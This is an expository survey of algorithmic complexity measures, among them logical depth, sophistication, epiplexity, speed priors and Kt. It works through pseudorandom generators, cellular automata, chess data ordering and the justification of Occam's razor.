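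The ranking is only weak evidence that the method measures depth, although it matches what one would expect. The researchers chose the pictures by hand to cover a range of apparent complexities and judged the result by whether it agreed with intuition. The PNG format also can't express a slow calculation. A short program could have reproduced the study's noise by running the pseudorandom generator that produced it, but PNG could only store the noise almost pixel by pixel. The method would miss great depth for the same reason. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the significance level, and that files a few bits longer might decompress faster. They suggest comparing several compressors.

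Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran small Turing machines instead of using compressors, and recorded the smallest and the fastest machine that printed each short string. They ran four elevenths of the roughly 26.6 trillion machines with five states and two symbols, and worked out most of the rest by symmetry. They too found no correlation between depth and complexity beyond what the theory predicts. The strings had to be short for an exhaustive search to be feasible, which limits how deep they can be.

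## Structure that can be found within a time limit

Finzi and colleagues object to sophistication because almost everything looks simple when computing time is unlimited. AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, ends up with a neural network of tens of millions of parameters. Yet the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly, given enough time. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A tiny program can generate them by checking every string in turn, so without a time limit all of formal mathematics counts as simple.

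Replacing K(x) in the definition of sophistication with K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, does not repair the definition. Finzi and colleagues show that it makes every string unsophisticated. Because K^t counts only programs that finish within t steps, a universal machine that stops after t steps, like the one Bloem and colleagues used against ordinary sophistication, can serve as the model of every string. If that machine takes 400 bits to describe and c is at least 400, no string has a sophistication above 400.

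### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues instead put the time limit on the models, and they describe sources rather than single strings. A source is a probability distribution over strings of n bits. A model is a program that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability it gives to any string, and turn coin flips into samples with those probabilities. Each model P has the score

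length of P + average of −log P(x),

where the average is over the strings x that the source produces. The length of the model with the lowest score is the source's epiplexity, and the second term for that model is its time-bounded entropy. The first measures structure and the second measures randomness.

A source might flip a coin 1,000 times, with a one in ten chance of heads each time. If a program that models the coin as fair takes 100 bits, its score is 1,100, because the flips take another 1,000 bits to encode. A program that states the bias might be 20 bits longer, but it reduces the average residual to 469 bits, for a score of 589. If no other model does better, the epiplexity is 120 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits.

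Running time is limited, as in K^t, but it adds nothing to the score. Raising the limit T cannot raise the lowest score, but it can raise or lower epiplexity, because the new best model may be longer or shorter than the old one.

A string's epiplexity is defined only once its source is specified. Suppose a pseudorandom generator has a 300-bit program and stretches a 500-bit seed to a million bits. If the source always uses the same seed, the best model contains both the program and the seed, so the epiplexity is about 800 bits and there is no randomness. If the source picks a new seed each time, the same output is almost pure noise. In machine learning, the source is usually a process that generates a dataset of independent examples, so one can estimate the average residual from a sample.

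The definition of epiplexity has no significance level, since it takes the exact minimum, but the objection of Bloem and colleagues still partly applies. When a short model and a long one have nearly equal scores, changing the universal machine can change which one scores lower, and the epiplexity then changes sharply. Such near-ties are less likely with large datasets but still possible.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the word in a second sense, to mean the information that an agent's internal state carries about the structure of its environment.

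### The pseudorandom generator

The generator's output is simple by all the older measures. Anyone who has the seed can print the million bits with a program of about 800 bits, so K(x) is at most about 800. The same bound holds for K^t(x) if t gives the generator time to finish. Levin's Kt adds only 27 bits for the running time if the generator takes 100 million steps. A million coin flips would score about a million on all three. But someone who sees only the output can't use the short program, because no efficient test distinguishes the output from coin flips.

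Finzi and colleagues prove that their measure treats the two alike. For a generator with random seeds and any polynomial time limit, the time-bounded entropy is at least

n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the largest advantage that any efficient test has in telling the output from coin flips. The epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. If ε is one in a billion, the million bits of output have a time-bounded entropy within about two bits of the maximum.

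The proof turns any model into a series of tests, one for each k from 1 to n. A string passes test k if the model gives it a probability of at least 2^(−(n−k)), which saves at least k of the n bits. Probabilities sum to at most one, so at most 2^(n−k) strings can pass, and a random string passes with probability at most 2^(−k). For k = 20, that is about one in a million. The model calculates probabilities quickly, so each test is efficient, and the generator's output can pass at most ε more often than random strings do. Adding up these chances over all k shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. This bounds epiplexity because the model that treats every string as equally likely already has a score of n plus a constant. A longer model would have to save as many bits as it adds, and it can save only 1 + nε on average.

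The generator doesn't qualify as a model. It produces samples quickly, but calculating the probability of a given string would require checking whether any of the 2^500 seeds produces it.

For an observer with limited time, a fast deterministic program has therefore turned 500 bits of randomness into nearly a million. Neither K nor Shannon's entropy (the average of −log of the true probability) allows such a gain. This gain is possible only because the program is hard to reverse. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation raises the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by at most about that program's length.

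*Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) cites a similar separation for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, some sequences have fast, short descriptions that polynomial-time betting strategies can't fully exploit.

### How much structure provably exists

A measure that is always close to zero would be useless, so it matters whether any source has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some sources over n bits have an epiplexity of at least a constant times log n. This guarantee is very weak, because log n is only about 20 for a million bits and about 43 for a terabyte, and even a loop that prints zeros takes more bits than that. They acknowledge that the result falls far short of the growth they estimate for real data.

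The construction uses a pseudorandom function, a fast function whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key. Suppose the key has 1,000 bits. The source prints 1,000 coin flips and then the function's output on them, which has a little over 4,000 bits. Describing the printed string takes about 2,000 bits with a model that contains the key (1,000 for the model and 1,000 for the coin flips), and more than 5,000 with a model that treats everything as noise.

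Any single program can do well for only a negligible fraction of keys; otherwise it would give an efficient way to tell the function's answers from random ones. There are only about 2,000 programs of up to 10 bits (10 is roughly the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). For long enough keys, the corresponding short programs together still do well for only a negligible fraction of keys, so for some key, which the proof doesn't identify, the best model must be longer.

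The guarantee is logarithmic because "negligible" only means smaller than one over any polynomial, so the argument can rule out only polynomially many programs. If the advantage of efficient tests shrank exponentially with the length of the key, the same counting argument would guarantee an amount of structure proportional to that length.

In this example, the best model contains the key, but an efficient observer generally couldn't find the key from the data. The definition limits how long a model may run but not how long it takes to find, so epiplexity can be higher than the amount of structure anyone could actually extract. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If one-way functions exist, then for every polynomial-time search method there is a family of targets that all have short, fast programs, and the method fails to find such a program for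 almost all of them.

### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Searching through all programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as their models. They measure the training process rather than the size of the network's file, which would greatly overstate how much the network has learned, especially if the network is large and there is little training data.

The simpler of their two methods is called prequential coding. Imagine that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each piece of data (a token) using the network's current predictions, and both then train their networks on it. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained network, and the total cost is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtracting what the same data would cost under the finished network leaves an estimate of the length of the network alone.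 On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the training curve and its final level. For three invented runs of a million tokens, the estimates would be:

| Data | Loss in bits per token | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 throughout | 0 |
| A repeated pattern | 5 for the first 1,000 tokens, then 0 | 5,000 bits |
| Structured text | 5 on average for the first 100,000 tokens, 3.2 on average for the rest, 3 at the end | 380,000 bits |

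Finzi and colleagues describe the subtraction as heuristic. Both quantities in it are only upper bounds on the corresponding complexities, so their difference may be too high or too low. The subtraction also relies on the rule for the complexity of a pair, which holds for K but not for Kt. The rule therefore guarantees only that a short program for the network exists, not that the program is fast.

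The more rigorous method, requential coding, uses two networks. A teacher trains on the real data, and a student trains on data that the teacher generates. The receiver needs data typical of the teacher rather than any particular data, so each token takes roughly the number of bits by which the student's predictions fall short of the teacher's. The total is the length of an actual program that rebuilds the student in a known time. This method takes two to ten times as long to run as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

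The time limit covers training as well as prediction under both methods. This partly closes the gap in the definition, because a network counts only if training can produce it within the limit.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combine the simpler method with published formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With their constants for text, the estimate for a trillion tokens approaches about 90 billion bits of structure as the amount of computation allowed grows, compared with about 2.7 trillion bits of randomness. The same formula gives only about 1.3 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of 8 × 8 pixel images. These figures depend on the amount of data, because a larger dataset justifies a more detailed model. Ten times as much text would have about five times as much structure.

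### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule consists of eight bits and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. They first ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row to get a typical starting row. They then used requential coding to estimate both quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows:

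| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Maximal | Close to zero |
| 54 | Fell slowly and kept falling | Medium | High |

The programs that generate the three datasets differ only in the eight bits of the rule and take about the same number of steps, so neither length nor running time distinguishes them. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a network can learn more and more of them.

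The result for rule 30 reflects the choice of networks more than the time limit. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, and even the smallest network does far more arithmetic than that for each row. The definition admits every program that runs within the time limit, so a short simulator would be the best model for all three rules. The epiplexity would be tiny in each case, and the time-bounded entropy close to zero. Finzi and colleagues list the use of a single network architecture and training method as a source of error and expect it to make little difference in most cases, but it seems to determine the result for rule 30.

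Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained networks to predict 64 steps of rule 54, and let some of them write out every fourth intermediate row. The networks that wrote out these rows did worse at small computing budgets. Above a certain budget they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Silva reports that a system that searches directly for programs recovered one for rule 30, and that 74.5 bits are enough to print the first 500 digits of the rule's centre column.

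*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies the measure to markets and treats this kind of dependence as a strength. It always defines epiplexity relative to a representation of the data, a prediction task, a class of models and a budget. That seems the right way to read the automaton results too. They show how much structure a certain kind of network picks up, which may be what someone choosing training data wants to know.

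### Changing the order of a chess game

Predicting data can take more structure than generating them. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with random sequences drawn from eight symbols, where a table gives the probability of each symbol given the one before it. They showed a network all, part or none of the table, followed by the sequence. The program that generated the sequences had nothing to infer, but when the network saw only part of the table, it had to use that part and infer the rest from the sequence. The network's estimated epiplexity was higher in this case than when it saw all of the table or none.

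The order of the data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues took games from the chess site Lichess and wrote each one both as the moves followed by the final position and as the final position followed by the moves. Calculating the final position from the moves is simple, but working out likely moves from the final position is much harder. The two formats have the same Shannon entropy and, up to a constant, the same K.

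The networks had 1 million to 160 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion tokens in each format. Both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were higher when the position came first. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface patterns that the two formats share.

They then trained 10-million-parameter networks from both groups on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On hard chess puzzles, the two did about equally well. At sorting positions into nine classes by how far ahead one side was, the network that had seen the position first was clearly more accurate. This fits the idea that a network learns more about the board from harder data. But the sorting task also presents the position first, as that network's training data had, so familiarity with the format might explain part of the advantage.

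### Whether epiplexity predicts usefulness

Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with more structure should help networks with unfamiliar tasks, but stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee this, since the structure may be irrelevant to the task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, a group that includes two of the original researchers, call the link "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). They trained a separate network of 124 million parameters on each of five kinds of text, such as scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia, and tested each network on seven tasks without further training. Estimated epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). With only five data points, one unusual kind of text could account for much of this correlation.

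They also used epiplexity to choose training data while a network was learning. This is awkward because the estimate needs the final loss, which nobody knows until training ends. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) makes the related complaint that neither method of estimation gives a cheap signal for each batch of data. Su and colleagues substitute the current loss for the final one and forecast how much each kind of text would add. The average accuracies over ten tasks were:

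| Method of choosing data | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| Best earlier method | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| Highest expected gain in epiplexity | 39.5% | 43.3% |

The advantage over the earlier method is well within the variation between training runs at the smaller size, but at the larger size it is half a percentage point, which exceeds that variation. The earlier method favours data on which the loss is falling quickly, and Finzi and colleagues had found that this tends to select data with high epiplexity. The small difference between the two methods is therefore not strong evidence against the idea, and the comparison with no selection is more informative.

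## The same programs and the same data under every measure

Suppose that three programs print the same string of 2^20 bits, or about a million. Program A contains the whole string and copies it to the output. Program B computes it from a short formula by a very slow method. Program C uses a faster method that takes 20 more bits to write down. The lengths and running times are invented, and the running times are rough powers of two:

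| Measure | A (stores the string) | B (short and slow) | C (slightly longer, fast) | Simplest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in bits | 1,048,676 | 300 | 320 | B |
| Running time, in steps | 2^20 | 2^60 | 2^24 | A |
| Levin cost: length + log(time) | 1,048,696 | 360 | 344 | C |
| S_Fast: 2 × length + log(time) | 2,097,372 | 660 | 664 | B |
| Length, with a limit of 2^40 steps | 1,048,676 | Excluded | 320 | C |
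| Length + 2^(−20) bits per step | 1,048,677 | About 1.1 trillion | 336 | C |
| Length + one bit per step | 2,097,252 | About 10^18 | 16,777,536 | A |

C wins under most of the compromises, although it is neither the shortest nor the fastest program. It is 20 bits longer than B, but its running time is 36 doublings shorter. Levin's measure counts each doubling as one bit, so C comes out 16 bits ahead. S_Fast counts length twice, so the extra length adds 40 to C's score while the shorter running time subtracts only 36, and B wins by 4. In general, C beats B when a doubling of running time counts for more than 20/36, or about 0.56, bits of length. It counts for 0.5 bits under S_Fast and 1 bit under Levin's measure. A would win only if a doubling counted for more than 262,000 bits.

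C also wins under any time limit from 2^24 steps to just under 2^60, and under any linear penalty between about 2 × 10^(−17) and 0.067 bits per step, a range of more than fifteen powers of ten. Someone choosing a limit or penalty without much guidance would therefore probably end up with C.

B is only 20 bits shorter than C, which is less than three characters of text, so a different universal machine could easily make C the shorter program. C is more than a million bits shorter than A, and it stays shorter under any change of machine whose interpreters are shorter than about 500,000 bits. Changing the machine can also reverse the other results. If a new machine squares every running time, B takes 2^120 steps, C takes 2^48 and A takes 2^40. C then scores better than B on S_Fast, by 688 to 720, and only A finishes within the limit of 2^40 steps.

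### Prior odds and the next bit

Converted into prior weights, these small differences in score become large differences in belief. Suppose that B continues the string with a 1 and C continues it with a 0, and ignore all other programs. Filan and colleagues use the standard rule, which divides the prior of the extended string by the prior of the string so far. The predictions are then:

| Prior | Odds of B against C | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Log loss if the favoured program is wrong |
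|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 20 bits |
| S_Kt | 1 to 65,536 | 0.0015% | 16 bits |
| S_Fast | 16 to 1 | 94% | 4.1 bits |

M and S_Kt make opposite predictions for the next bit, each with probability close to 1. B and C have printed exactly the same million bits, so the data can't show which prediction is right until the next bit rules out whichever program gets it wrong. A person who started with the wrong prior incurs the loss in the last column once and then predicts with the right program.

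Ignoring A makes no difference here. Programs that store the string can continue it in any way, so they don't favour either bit, and their combined weight is negligible.

If B and C keep making the same predictions, their odds never change under M, but they do under the speed priors, because both programs' running times keep growing. Suppose C's running time grows in proportion to the amount of data and B's grows with the square of that amount. Each time the data double, B's time quadruples and C's doubles, so the odds shift by a factor of two towards C. Under S_Fast, B's advantage of 16 to 1 disappears after four doublings, at about 17 million bits, and C is ahead from then on. The odds under a speed prior can therefore reverse even when neither hypothesis has made a wrong prediction.

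### How deep the string is

The logical depth of the string depends on which of the three programs count as near-shortest. If B is the shortest program for the string, the depth at significance level c is:

| Significance level c, in bits | Fastest program allowed | Depth, in steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | B | 2^60 | 37 years |
| 20 to 1,048,375 | C | 2^24 | 17 milliseconds |
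| 1,048,376 or more | A | 2^20 | 1 millisecond |

Raising c from 19 to 20 divides the depth by 2^36, or about 69 billion. Much larger falls are possible. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) describes an infinite sequence of ever longer strings, each with its own significance level. At these levels, the depth grows faster than any computable function, but raising each level by one bit makes it computable.

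The table uses the simpler definition of depth, while theirs is close to Bennett's original, which admits any nearly incompressible program. If C contains 20 bits that nobody can derive from the string, it may be incompressible even though B is shorter. C then qualifies at c = 0, and the string has a depth of at most 2^24 steps at every level. If those 20 bits are redundant, C qualifies only at a larger c. The string's depth can therefore be 37 years of computation under one definition and a fraction of a second under the other, and the lengths and times of the three programs aren't enough to decide between them.

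One can also fix the time limit and measure depth in bits. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) discusses the difference K^t(x) − K(x), the number of extra bits a program needs to finish within t steps. With a limit of 2^40 steps the difference is 20 bits, and with a limit of 2^22 steps it is 1,048,376 bits. This version separates two cases that a single depth value can fail to distinguish: a string that a fast program can produce with a few extra bits, and a string that no fast program can compress.

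### The six test strings

The measures differ even more on different kinds of data. In the next table, the first five strings have 2^20 digits each. The biased coin comes up 0 with probability 4/5. The pseudorandom generator draws a new 500-bit seed each time and takes 100 million steps to stretch it.

The table uses the halting string for programs of up to 1,000 bits, which has about 2^1001 digits. A halting string of about a million digits would cover only programs of up to 19 bits, which are too short to do anything interesting on an ordinary machine. The values in bits leave out fixed program text, such as the loop that prints zeros, the formula for pi or the generator's code. The depths are for a significance level of 200 bits, and all but the last are rough figures for straightforward programs.

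| String | K, bits | Kt, bits | Sophistication, bits | Depth, steps | Epiplexity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Near 0 | 20 | Near 0 | 1 million | – |
| Fair coin flips | 1,048,576 | 1,048,596 | Near 0 | 1 million | Near 0 |
| Biased coin flips | 757,000 | 757,000 | Near 0 | 50 million | Near 0 |
| Digits of pi | Near 0 | 40 | Near 0 | 1 trillion | – |
| Pseudorandom output | 500 | 527 | Near 0 | 100 million | Near 0 |
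| Halting string | 1,000 | More than 2^800 | 400 to 1,000 | More than BB(500) | – |

**Zeros and fair coin flips.** K is much higher for the coin flips than for the zeros because it counts the million bits that record how the coin fell. Sophistication does not count those bits. Both strings have about the lowest depth possible, which Ay and colleagues put at roughly the length of the string.

**Fair and biased coin flips.** The bias lowers K by about 290,000 bits but adds almost nothing to sophistication or epiplexity, because a program can state the probability once and use it to shorten the description of every digit that follows. A probability such as 4/5 takes only a few bits to state, and a less convenient one would take about 10 because a million flips don't justify more precision.

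The string of zeros and the digits of pi both have a K near zero, but the digits of pi are about a million times as deep. In Levin's Kt, which adds one bit for each doubling of running time, that factor adds only 20 bits. Faster methods for computing pi exist, but their programs are longer, perhaps by a few thousand bits. The extra length outweighs the bits saved on time, so the slow method still determines Kt. Depth falls only when the significance level is high enough to admit the faster program.

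**Pi and pseudorandom output.** Sophistication is near zero for both, because a short program with a generous time limit can serve as the model of either. But anyone who suspects that a string contains the digits of pi can check and predict the rest, whereas nobody can efficiently find a secure generator's seed. K and Kt don't include the difficulty of finding the seed, so under both measures the generator's output is about 2,000 times as simple as coin flips. The measures of Finzi and colleagues are almost the same for the generator's output and coin flips, with a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits for each.

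Epiplexity can't distinguish regular data from noise without time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues mention a source that prints 0101… or 1010… with equal probability. Its epiplexity is below a constant, like a fair coin's, and only its low time-bounded entropy shows how regular it is. The table gives no epiplexity for zeros, pi and the halting string because they have no specified source.

### Why the halting string moves from one end to the other

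The halting string is simpler under K than either kind of coin-flip string, even though it is far longer. Its K is small because the number of halting programs determines the whole string, and that number takes 1,001 bits to write down. The halting string is the most complex string in the table under Kt.

This makes it slightly simpler than some strings that represent other recursively enumerable sets. A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members, even if no program can always recognise what doesn't belong to it. The programs that halt form such a set. A string can represent any such set of numbers, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for each other number. The first n digits have a complexity of at most 2 log n plus a constant, according to *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*. Half of these bits give the number of 1s, and the other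 half give the string's length. Kummer proved that some sets need about 2 log n bits for infinitely many n. The halting string in the table needs only half as many because it stops exactly where the 1,000-bit programs end, so the number of 1s, written with 1,001 digits, also shows where to stop.

Kt is large because any program for the string must be extremely long or extremely slow. The argument that the halting string is deep also works with an ordinary time limit, such as 2 to the power of 2^1001 steps. Such a limit takes few bits to write down, which leaves room for about 2^800 different programs that each rule out at least half of the remaining candidates. Any program that prints the string within the limit must therefore have more than 2^800 bits. If a program takes longer than the limit, the logarithm of its running time alone is more than 2^1001, so Kt is above 2^800 in both cases.

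Barzdins had proved the general result in 1968. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi quote his lemma in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008). It states that there is a recursively enumerable set for which, under every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints the first n digits in time has at least a fixed fraction of n bits, even if the program is given n. The fraction depends on the limit and may be tiny. In the example here, 2^800 is only one part in 2^201 of the length, but it is still far more than 1,000.

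They also show that such gaps are common among the n-bit strings that a program of at most 10 log n bits can print when given n. For any computable time limit and large enough n, a fixed fraction of these strings can be printed within the limit only by programs at least n minus a few bits long. The construction runs every shorter program up to the limit and picks strings that none of them printed. If the limit is 2^n steps, any slower program's length plus the log of its running time exceeds n, so these strings have almost the highest possible Kt despite their tiny K. Another fixed fraction of the same set can be printed quickly by equally short programs. Knowing only that a string has low K therefore gives little idea of its Kt.

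The halting string's sophistication is more moderate. It is at most K plus a constant and at least about 400 bits. A near-shortest description with a smaller model would finish before some halting 500-bit program does, and no near-shortest description can print the string that soon. Between 40% and 100% of the information in the halting string is therefore structure, but this structure is a negligible fraction of the string's length.

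For infinite sequences, a definition of depth without a significance level separates the halting problem from the other examples. In *Relativized depth* (2021), a sequence is deep if K^t − K for its first n digits grows without limit under every computable time limit. Every computable sequence is shallow by this definition, including zeros, pi and the output of a generator with a fixed seed. Every sequence that is random in the standard sense is also shallow, but the halting problem is deep. Equivalently, a sequence is deep if the universal prior's probability for its first n digits eventually exceeds that of every computable distribution by any given factor. The fair-coin distribution gives typical fair-coin flips about as much probability as the universal prior does, and the same holds for a biased coin's distribution and its typical flips. No computable distribution matches the universal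 prior in this way on the halting problem.

### What three priors expect from the same history

Someone who has found program C but not program B has a 320-bit description and must decide whether to search for a shorter one. The search so far may provide some evidence about whether to continue. Herrmann and Schmidhuber calculate what to expect from the search under three priors.

They summarise the history with three numbers. The best description so far has k bits. The last improvement came at time m, and the search has now reached time t. Both times are on the Busy Beaver scale, so t = 150 means BB(150) steps. The first prior is a length prior, which writes the string with every bit doubled and the ending 01, and gives it the weight 2^(−2n − 2) if it has n bits. The others are the universal prior and S_Fast. Leaving out factors polynomial in n, they obtain:

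| Prior | Chance of another improvement | Expected final length if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length prior | 2^(−(t − m)) | k − 2 |
| Universal prior | 2^(−(t − m)) | (k + t)/2 |
| Speed prior | Close to 0 | (k + t − 1)/2 |

The formulas come from counting strings. About 2^(k' − m') strings have a curve that last drops at time m' and ends at a complexity of k'. Under the length prior, all strings of the same length have the same weight, so probability depends only on this count. Each further bit of compression halves the count, so large improvements are rare and the average is 2 bits. Under the universal prior, each string has weight 2^(−k'), and multiplying this by the count cancels k' and leaves 2^(−m'). Every final length between t and k is then about equally probable, and the average is halfway between them.

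Suppose that k is 1,000, m is 50 and t is 150. If there is another improvement, it ends at an expected 998 bits under the length prior and 575 under the universal prior. An improvement is also about 849 times as probable under the universal prior, so the expected saving is about 180,000 times as large, which matches the general formula ¼(k − t − 1)(k − t).

This ratio is less important than it sounds, because the formula applies only when the time since the last improvement is much larger than log n. In the example, the chance of an improvement is around 2^(−100) under either prior, apart from the polynomial factors, so giving up is the better choice under both. The universal prior gives improvement a higher probability, but only when improvement is already very unlikely.

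By the same calculation, about half of the remaining chance lies in the next unit of the Busy Beaver scale, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. The size and number of earlier improvements hardly matter. This conflicts with many practical methods that use the size of recent gains to choose what a machine should learn next. But the result depends on the prior. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, calls it highly sensitive to the distribution of objects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect a long record of steady discoveries to count for more in structured subjects such as biology or climate science.

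The value for the speed prior looks too low. When a string's curve drops again, the proof counts only the weight of the slow program behind the new drop. But a speed prior adds up the weights of all the string's programs, including the faster one that was the best before the drop. Strings with and without a further drop would then have about the same weight, so the chance of a drop would be close to the fraction of strings that have one. That is roughly the length prior's value, 2^(−(t − m)). It is small after a long wait, but the proof's value is smaller by a ratio of two Busy Beaver numbers.

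Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a different reason for caution. They consider running times on this scale extreme and expect the speed prior to be less pessimistic at realistic ones. Among the three programs, for example, S_Fast still gives B 16 times the weight of C, although B takes 69 billion times as long.

### Tests with small programs

To see whether the pattern holds at feasible running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length on three very different systems, all of them universal in their unrestricted form:

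| System | Programs | Number of runs | When a program halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | All sets of rules with a combined length of up to 13 | About 120 million | When it reaches a halting symbol |
| Rule 110 | All starting patterns of up to 25 bits | About 34 million | When the row of cells repeats an earlier state |
| Brainfuck | All programs of up to 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion | When it reaches the end of the program |

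A 2-tag system deletes the first two symbols of a word and appends a fixed string that depends on the first of them. Here every run began with the word "aaa". Rule 110 is an elementary cellular automaton, run here on a ring of 512 cells. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions, used here without the one that reads input. Any program still running after 100,000 steps counted as never halting.

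Many strings were the output of several programs with different lengths and running times. For each of these strings, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could plot the actual length of the shortest program against time. They stopped at various points along each curve and recorded how much more the string was compressed after that point, weighting the strings by each of the three priors.

In all three systems, the average remaining improvement shrank as the time since the last improvement grew, and most of it came soon after the stopping point. As in the theory, the expected remaining improvement was largest under the universal prior. Some of the decline is built into the method. The data could not include improvements after 100,000 steps, so the remaining improvement had to reach zero by then. The programs were also so short that no curve could fall very far. The decline at stopping points well before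 the 100,000-step limit is better evidence.

The results for the speed prior departed furthest from the theory. Under this prior, the expected further improvement should have been almost zero, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that the bias against long running times was much weaker than predicted. The logarithm would explain this, because a running time of 100,000 steps adds less than 17 bits to a program's score. If the fast programs for a string also keep their weight after a slower one is found, as the argument above suggests, the expected improvement would have been higher still.

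The departure was greatest for Rule 110, where the speed prior and the universal prior gave similar results. A pattern of cells typically needs a warm-up period before it produces complicated interactions, so this system has no very fast programs. If every program took between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, for instance, running time could change their relative weights by at most a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. The speed prior differs noticeably from the universal prior only when some competing programs are much faster than others.

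## Reasons for believing the simpler program

Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* points out that 250 also fits a rule. The formula n⁵ − 5n⁴ − 15n³ + 125n² − 224n + 120 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and 250 for n = 5. Similarly, Schmidhuber notes that nobody can currently check that apples fall in other galaxies, but everyone believes it because one law of gravitation is simpler than separate laws for separate planets.

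A measure of simplicity can rank the two rules for the sequence, but a ranking alone gives no reason to expect 10. It is circular to argue that we should expect it because simple theories have worked well before. The hypothesis that simple theories succeed until next year and fail from then on fits the record just as well, and we can reject that hypothesis only if we already prefer simpler ones.

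### Infinitely many programs

One argument avoids the circle by using only the rules of probability. The probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to at most one, so fewer than a million programs can have a probability above one in a million. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length. Therefore, under any prior, every program beyond some length has a probability below one in a million. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber uses this reasoning against the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion to give all mathematical structures equal weight. Infinitely many structures can't all have the same nonzero probability, so Schmidhuber concludes that we need weights based on complexity.

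The premises are true, but they support a much weaker conclusion. A prior can make longer programs more probable up to a billion bits and less probable only beyond that length. Such a prior would favour the longer of almost any two hypotheses anyone has ever compared. A prior can also give half its weight to one particular million-bit program.

The argument works equally well for other orderings. Only finitely many programs halt within t steps, because a program can read at most t bits of its own text in that time. Slow programs must therefore also have little weight on average. The same is true of programs with a high Levin cost. One could even number all programs in an arbitrary order and conclude that those with high numbers are improbable.

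Complex outcomes can also be probable as a group even when each one is improbable. Each sequence of a million coin flips has a negligible probability, but the one that occurs will almost certainly be complex. Schmidhuber calls Occam's razor only partially justified for a related reason. Under one of his priors over whole histories of the universe, each very complex history has almost no probability, but their total probability doesn't shrink to zero.

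### What makes the universal prior reliable

A more ambitious argument starts from the success of the universal prior M, which gives short programs more weight. If some program can compute the probabilities of the source, M's predictions converge to them. On this argument, anyone who wants to predict well should therefore favour short programs.

Sterkenburg objects to the last step. M is provably reliable because of its dominance, which means that for each computable hypothesis, M gives every string at least a fixed share of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* also calls dominance "the central ingredient in the convergence proof". But a mixture has this property whenever it gives every hypothesis some positive weight, whether or not the weights favour short programs.

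Suppose we swap the weights of two deterministic programs, one 20 bits long and the other 1,000. Before the swap, M makes at most about 20 mistakes if the short program generates the data and about 1,000 if the long one does. After the swap, the limits are about 1,000 for the short program and 20 for the long one. The new predictor still learns every computable sequence. Whether it is better than M depends on which program is more likely to generate the data, which is what the argument was supposed to settle.

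A defender of M could reply that it is never much worse than any other computable weighting. If a 500-bit program approximates the alternative mixture from below, M's total log loss exceeds that mixture's by at most about 500 bits on any data. But a similar guarantee holds in the other direction. According to a representation theorem that Sterkenburg presents, a mixture of all the hypotheses that a machine can approximate from below, with any computable positive weights, is itself a universal prior. The alternative is therefore never much worse than M either. The theorem also implies that the alternative weights amount to program length on some other universal machine, so choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing the machine.

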